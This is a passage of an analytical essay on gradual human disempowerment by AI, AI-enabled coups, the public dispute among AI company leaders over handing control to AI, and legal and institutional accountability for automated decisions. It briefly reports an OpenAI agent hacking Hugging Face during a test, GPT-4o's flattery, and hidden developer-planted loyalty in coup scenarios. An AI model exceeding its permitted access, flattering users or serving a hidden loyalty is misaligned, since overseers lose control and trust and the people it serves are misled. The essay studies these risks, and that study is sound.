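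If the economy stopped serving people, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would replace the lost wages but make people dependent on a government that used to depend on them. Companies can also influence the state that is supposed to restrain them, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway both legislators and public opinion.

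People as a whole could lose influence even if every company had effective control of its own models, much as the owners of firms are said to be subject to competition even though they control their firms. The result might be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the states that surround them. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

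The steps of the argument rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them | Dependence observed, its effect inferred | Labour's share of output; the history of taxation and of rentier states |
| AI can replace most human work | Observed for some tasks, forecast for most | Tests of AI systems; extrapolation |
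| Companies, governments and individuals have reasons to adopt it | Observed | Present use; that those who hold back will lose out is inferred |
| Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less | Inferred | Rentier states, which still need some people |
| Lost influence in one sphere weakens correction in the others | Inferred | Past lobbying and propaganda |
| The loss becomes worldwide and permanent | Forecast | No precedent |

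### What people would lose

The philosopher Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. *Domination* means that someone has illegitimate power over you. *Incapacitation* means losing the power to build a good life, for example because you cannot get food or form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity losing influence over the course of civilisation. One kind can occur without another. If AI systems left the Earth to people and settled the rest of the galaxy, people might still live well here, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

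Bales was writing about AI systems that seize power, and deliberately set aside the possibility that people lose control of the world without a seizure. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement also apply to that case because they describe what people lack, whatever the cause. Bales allows that many systems with modest goals could together bring about either one, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field although no single locust eats much. Domination is harder to apply because it requires a dominator. Gradual disempowerment would involve domination only if some AI agents held power themselves, if owners or officials held it through them, or if Jaarte is right that a diffuse collective can dominate.

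Bales and Kulveit et al. also draw different lessons from the possibility that AI will no longer need human work. Bales points out that very capable systems would gain little from controlling people, which makes domination less likely. Kulveit et al. see people being unnecessary as the main danger. Both may be right, since a factory owner who no longer needs a village's labour has no reason to control the villagers or maintain their road.

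*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI permanently disempowers people only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. It notes that people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. Robodebt involved dependence on an automated system, but the loss of influence was not permanent, because the government eventually stopped the scheme and refunded its victims. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which the lawyers and investigators who uncover such mistakes also rely on AI.

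### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Psychologists also find that people often try to restore a freedom they feel is under threat.

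Jedlička expects societies to divide. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by those who have lost work or independence. The outcome would differ from place to place because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour markets and ways of handling dissent. This makes a single worldwide path to disempowerment less likely. Jedlička introduces the term *social singularity* for an upheaval set off by people's expectations about AI before the technology arrives. On this view, a prediction of disempowerment could frighten people into preventing it.

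This is a gap in the original argument, in which Kulveit and colleagues treat resistance mainly as something that an AI-equipped police force could foresee and suppress. But people who resist may not succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval. The writers' strike supports both sides. It put pressure on the studios because they needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of need will disappear. If they are right, resistance is most likely to work early, when people have lost the least and have the least reason to organise.

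*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests why people might react too late. Governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow changes, so they use up the experts and money they would need to question automated decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observations of real governments, so the simulations show how the process could work but not how likely it is.

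### Owners and coups

Other critics think somebody would take the power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running, and any of them could refuse. AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one leader from the start. Their developers might have given them a loyalty that nobody else could detect, or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems.

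This argument begins with the same fact as gradual disempowerment, that rulers need other people's cooperation, but it ends with an identifiable ruler, so Lukes and Pettit could easily say who held the power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power may become concentrated, but they think owners could lose it too, because AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. They cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who were powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the aristocrats lost power to other people, the example shows that owners can lose power, but not that they can lose it without anyone else gaining it.

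The rival account fits the present better. If competition had taken every choice away from AI companies, none of them could slow down, but some have. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, at a "real competitive cost". By Lukes's test, companies that can do this hold power over what happens next. But these are short pauses by leading companies, and a company near bankruptcy would find it much harder to pause for a year.

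A gradual loss of public influence could also make a coup easier. If a government had gradually stopped needing its citizens' work and taxes, plotters would need to win over fewer people to seize power.

### Can institutions adapt?

A more optimistic reply is that people would keep their votes even if they lost their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents and considers the objection that such corporations would come to own much of the economy. It answers that governments could tax them and pass the money on to people, especially those who had lost their jobs. These taxes might distort the economy less, because AI systems may not value leisure and so would not work less when taxed. People would still elect their representatives and could regulate AI.

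Two examples support this reply. Retired people do not work or strike, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so living partly on oil money does not by itself make a government ignore its citizens. Both examples count against the fourth step in the table, at least where democratic institutions are already strong. They are not decisive, because retired people have working relatives, most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and no country has tested whether votes are enough when hardly anyone's work is needed.

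Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that a vote will keep its value if politicians rely on AI to draft laws, and even to tell them what the law is. A vote would lose value if neither the politicians nor anyone they could ask was able to check the AI's advice. Merely using AI for advice would not have that effect, since politicians have always relied on experts.

### What the indicators measure

The second step in the table has advanced quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At its launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. According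 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

These figures measure what AI can do or how much of a task it does, not influence. In a freelance project, the client decides what to order and whether to accept the work. We cannot infer who decides what code is for from the share of it that Claude writes. People at a company could still make every important decision if AI wrote all the code, and they could also write the code themselves but let a model choose the products.

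Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how hard laws are for people to understand. They also present a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Familiar economic figures could therefore mislead, and rising wages would be poor evidence that people were keeping their influence.

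### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026, heads of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to AI. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". In an interview on 18 November, he warned that control could pass to AI by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

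On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these remarks were aimed at Anthropic. Unnamed sources told Mills that some of its employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the expectation of a handover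 was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from carrying out tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he sees both benefits and dangers. He did not mention his February remark, though it may well have been about tasks of this kind. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin,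 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it shared their aims perfectly. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In a September post described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman had already said that AI could go very badly in two ways, with people losing control to AI or power concentrating in one person or company. These roughly match the fears of Kulveit and colleagues and of Davidson and colleagues, respectively.

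None of these leaders publicly defended letting AI govern, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. But Amodei distinguishes between AI carrying out tasks and AI governing, and Kulveit and colleagues think societies could move from the first to the second without noticing. A ministry might first have a model summarise letters from the public, then draft regulations, then recommend which ones to adopt. Each of these is a task, and a minister would still sign the result. OpenAI's limit might not prevent this either, since a model could replace a civil servant without being superintelligent, as long as it was faster, cheaper and good enough that nobody checked its work.

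## Who is answerable, and what can be done

Suppose a minister signs a regulation that a model drafted and nobody checked, and the regulation ruins thousands of families. The minister has to answer for it in parliament, but may truthfully say that nobody saw the problem coming. People's views on what should happen next depend partly on who they think held the power.

Those who think power always belongs to someone would look for the office or company that could have checked the draft, and make it more accountable to courts or voters. Those who think structures hold power would change the budgets and deadlines that left too little money or time for checking. A reader of Foucault might start with the families and help them dispute the category the regulation put them in, while an actor-network theorist would trace the steps from draft to harm and look for the easiest one to change. If the model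 itself briefly held power, someone needs to be able to stop the next model in time, and to be liable if they fail.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control its behaviour. If a machine follows fixed rules, we can blame the programmer who wrote a bad rule or the operator who ignored the manual. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that our usual ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

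But whoever releases such a machine knows that it is unpredictable. A dog's owner cannot know whom it will bite, but in many countries must pay for the injury anyway. Similarly, OpenAI did not foresee that one of its agents would hack Hugging Face during a test. But a company tests an agent because it cannot be sure what the agent will do, and it decides what the agent can access during the test.

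This reply shows that somebody is answerable for taking the risk, though they may not deserve blame. Suppose a hospital introduces a diagnostic program after careful trials, and the program misses one patient's cancer for a reason no expert could have found. The hospital acted reasonably, so blaming it would be unfair, but lawmakers can still make it compensate the patient. Matthias may therefore be right that there is sometimes nobody to blame.

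Another reply is that an organisation can answer as a whole. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed because prosecutors could not prove that any one senior manager was guilty. Discussing the disaster in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit argued that a company that can judge what is right and act on that judgement is fit to be held responsible itself. Otherwise, people could avoid responsibility by dividing up the work so that no individual is guilty. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can answer for GPT-4o's flattery even if no one identifies the engineer who caused it.

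But this works only for organised bodies. Two petrol stations whose separate programs have learned to keep prices high do not form a company, and neither do the investors in Jaarte's Capital Flight.

### A duty that does not depend on guilt

Iris Marion Young developed her *social connection model* for cases like these, most fully in the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She contrasts it with the liability model that courts use, in which finding particular people guilty of a past harm tends to clear everyone else. On her model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have broken no rule. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can discharge it only by acting together.

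Young's main example is the clothing industry, in which shoppers, brands and factory owners all contribute to sweatshop conditions but do not all have the same obligations to change them. She suggests that people ask four questions about their own position: how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that could act jointly.

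We can try these questions on pymetrics, the company whose hiring games screened more than three million people.

| | Power over the pattern | Benefit from it | Interest in changing it | Capacity for joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **pymetrics** | High. It could change its models and how long it reused results | Fees | Weak, apart from its reputation | Strong. It dealt with all 156 employers |
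| **Employers** | Moderate. They could interview people the models rejected | Cheaper screening | Some, since they lost good candidates | Moderate, through trade associations |
| **Current staff whose results trained the models** | Low | They had the jobs | Weak | Moderate where they had a union |
| **Rejected applicants** | Almost none | None | Strong | Weak. They did not know one another |

Young's questions cover people whom a court would ignore. Staff who played the games helped define what a good applicant looks like, and their union could ask what the employer did with the results. The questions also suggest what employers could do together, such as demand that the supplier end its practice of reusing one set of results for 330 days, or that it randomise between equally good models.

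The applicants had the strongest interest in change but almost no power to bring it about, and the party with the most power had little interest in it. Young knew that power and interest often belong to different people, and hoped that organised victims would put pressure on the powerful. Organising is harder for applicants who fail the same games at home because, unlike sweatshop workers, they do not know who the others are. Young's model also adds fairly little when one supplier is central, since a court looking for a culprit would have started with pymetrics too.

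In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to the idea that this responsibility never involves blame. If someone has a duty to help change something and does nothing for years, at some point they are at fault. Nussbaum seems to be right, and her correction makes the model more useful, because people can very easily leave a shared duty to others if they are never blamed for neglecting it.

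### When a score is already a decision

Courts have less freedom than philosophers in deciding who is answerable, because they need a defendant. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who consents can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Whether these protections apply depends on which step in the process counts as the decision.

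In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a company that produces a credit score is making a decision or only supplying information. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company answered only in general terms. It said that the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because only the lender would be responsible for explaining the decision, and it could not explain a score it had not produced.

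In February 2025 the Court decided what such a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles the company had applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

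The teacher who was refused a loan over a disputed $90 phone bill would have a much stronger case under these rulings. Her bank applied a fixed cut-off without exceptions, so a court could hardly deny that the bank's decision drew strongly on the score. The bureau would then have to explain the score, and the most useful explanation would be that she would have passed without the phone bill. However, a bank could weaken her case by having an official look briefly at each file and record some other reason for the decision. An applicant would find it hard to prove that the official always follows the score.

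### Can the seller of the software be liable?

An American court is considering a similar question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform, and all of them rejected him. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts Mobley's allegation that the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

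American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and under that person's control, as a recruitment firm does for its clients. This definition does not depend on whether software has beliefs or aims. Mobley claims that Workday, the company, was the employers' agent.

Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that before a hearing in 2024, the court asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected everyone from historically Black colleges. That July, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let Mobley continue to argue that the software put some groups at a disproportionate disadvantage, regardless of intent. According to Mobley, Workday's software took part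 in the decisions by recommending some people and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over forty, where the program's maker would not be the employer's agent.

An agent must be under its principal's control, but employers cannot see Workday's rules. Chang replies that the test is the right to control, even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer can switch a feature off, overrule a rejection or end the contract. For products that only recommend candidates, Chang would ask whether recruiters almost always follow the recommendation. This is close to the European test of whether a decision draws strongly on a score, and it depends on what people actually do rather than on their job titles.

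Vendors may object that this liability would cripple the software industry. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. Chang accepts a more serious limit, which is that someone who only publishes a model for download is nobody's agent. The employer who runs the copy is then solely liable for it.

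The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its headquarters there, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday argues that the federal age law does not let applicants sue over unintended effects, and two appeals courts have read the law that way, according to HR Dive. Lin disagrees, and Morse (2026) reports in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* that Workday failed in July to get permission for an immediate appeal.

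The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of possibly millions of applicants. They argue, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, that Workday applied common screening logic across many employers. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that each customer configures the tools, and that there is no evidence the tools ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated, or decided after a trial that Workday was anyone's agent.

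Workday's point about evidence is good, because software cannot have harmed an applicant it never scored, but it is much weaker as an account of who is answerable. Each employer sees only its own rejections, so if only employers can be liable, nobody answers for a pattern that appears only across employers. Even a victory for Mobley would address only part of that pattern, because the law protects people from discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Juan, the qualified applicant whom a shared model rejects because of a quirk, would still have no claim.

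### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act instead sets out each company's duties in advance. For "high-risk" systems, the provider, which develops the system, must assess its risks, check the training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as a bank or an employer, must assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. This partly answers Matthias, because a provider that cannot predict every output can still test the system and build in a way to stop it, and regulators can fine a provider that fails to do so.

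Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Until December 2027, a rejected borrower in the EU has to rely mainly on the data protection rights in the two court rulings.

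The duties also apply to one system at a time. Two suppliers whose programs reject the same people could each comply in full.

### Explaining power to the public

The Austrian customer's right to an explanation belongs to her alone. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern by computer owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, because people can authorise and restrain power only if they can find out how its holders use it. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables and has a computer choose them in secret, without any record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot tell whether this person has any authority, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give the constable any.

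He does not ask for an account of every number inside a model. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out:

- which rules the system applied, and on what data;
- whether it treats similar people alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its verdict;
- which people made which choices, and who authorised them to.

Governments have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to platforms, which escape liability if they promptly take down pirated material. Predictably, the platforms remove too much. Lazar says that they are in effect rewriting copyright law without anyone's permission, and that citizens need explanations to see that this is happening.

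One objection is that a system's accuracy matters more than whether people understand how it works. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can show whether the drug works, and that doctors generally want what their patients want. Neither is true of a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. If the judge keeps him in jail because of the prediction, nobody will know whether it was right.

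That reply is convincing, but people may understand a system perfectly and still be unable to change it, which is the main weakness of explanations. A platform could publish its ranking rule and keep using it. Lazar would agree that explanation is not enough, since he treats it as a condition of holding the powerful to account. His proposal also assumes that somebody exercises the power. Each petrol station could explain its own pricing program truthfully, and drivers would still not know why both stations charge more. Competition law also tends to have nobody to hold liable in such cases.

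### Fifty-one citizens and a feed

Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* proposes changing who makes the decisions in the largest social media and search companies by placing a citizen board inside each one. The board would have 51 members, drawn by lot to reflect the population, who would serve for three years and receive substantial pay. A third would leave each year, so that experienced members could teach the new ones and members would not depend too heavily on experts. The ten largest political parties would each appoint one adviser.

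The board could freeze an algorithm, veto a new one or commission a replacement from a university or from the company's own staff. It would have to defend its decisions at public hearings, and courts could overturn those that violated free speech or discriminated. When experts disagreed, the board could make them debate in front of it. Campaign groups that collected enough signatures could help set its agenda.

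Aytac prefers this to ordinary regulation because politicians have a stake in what voters see, and letting them control it would be like letting defendants choose their own jury. He also rejects breaking the companies up, because people value a large network for its size and the smaller companies would still write the algorithms.

A board of 51 is a small sample. If the organisers simply drew names at random, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have no member on it with a probability of

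0.98⁵¹ ≈ 0.36

If five companies each had a board of 51 members, the chance that the group had nobody on any of them would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Aytac calls 51 far from ideal and would reserve places for important groups. But service would be voluntary, so people with strong opinions about social media might still be more likely to accept.

The most important objection is that voters could not remove the boards' members, even though a majority of 26 people could change what a whole country reads. Aytac answers that the boards would take power away from companies that nobody elected either. That is a fair comparison with the companies, but it doesn't show that the boards would be better than an elected parliament. The case for choosing them over a parliament depends on how far politicians would abuse control of a feed. Aytac's proposal also assumes that a feed has a centre where a board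 could be put. The studies of X and Facebook support this assumption, but a market of separate pricing programs has no such centre for a board to control.

### Appeals, and the excuse that nobody is in charge

A right to contest a decision is the most modest of these remedies, and it already exists in many places. It suits the view that domination means being at someone's mercy, since a customer who can appeal no longer depends entirely on the bank's goodwill. But it requires that there be a decision and that the person affected know about it. Voters whom a feed nudges by half a percentage point have no decision to appeal. Experts think there may be few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants do not know employers use it, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

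Appeals also tend to correct individual decisions without changing the rule behind them, as happened for years under Robodebt. If a rule wrongly excludes 10,000 people, 3 per cent of them appeal and every appeal succeeds, 9,700 people still don't get what they were due, and they are probably the ones with the least time and money. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring any organisation that loses an appeal to review every similar case.

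The strongest practical objection to saying that power has no centre is that any remedy can fail if the people with power convincingly deny having it. SCHUFA said that banks decided, and Workday says that employers do. Both were describing a real division of labour, no doubt sincerely, but a company can also choose a division of labour because it spreads responsibility thinly. Some lawmakers have started to rule out such excuses. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

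The opposite mistake is to blame whoever is nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Rules that require human oversight could put more people in this position. A bank might comply by employing a reviewer who has 30 seconds for each file and no say over the threshold. Under Davies's test, people are accountable for a decision to the extent that they can change it, so most of the responsibility for a bad refusal would lie with the managers who set the threshold and the time limit.
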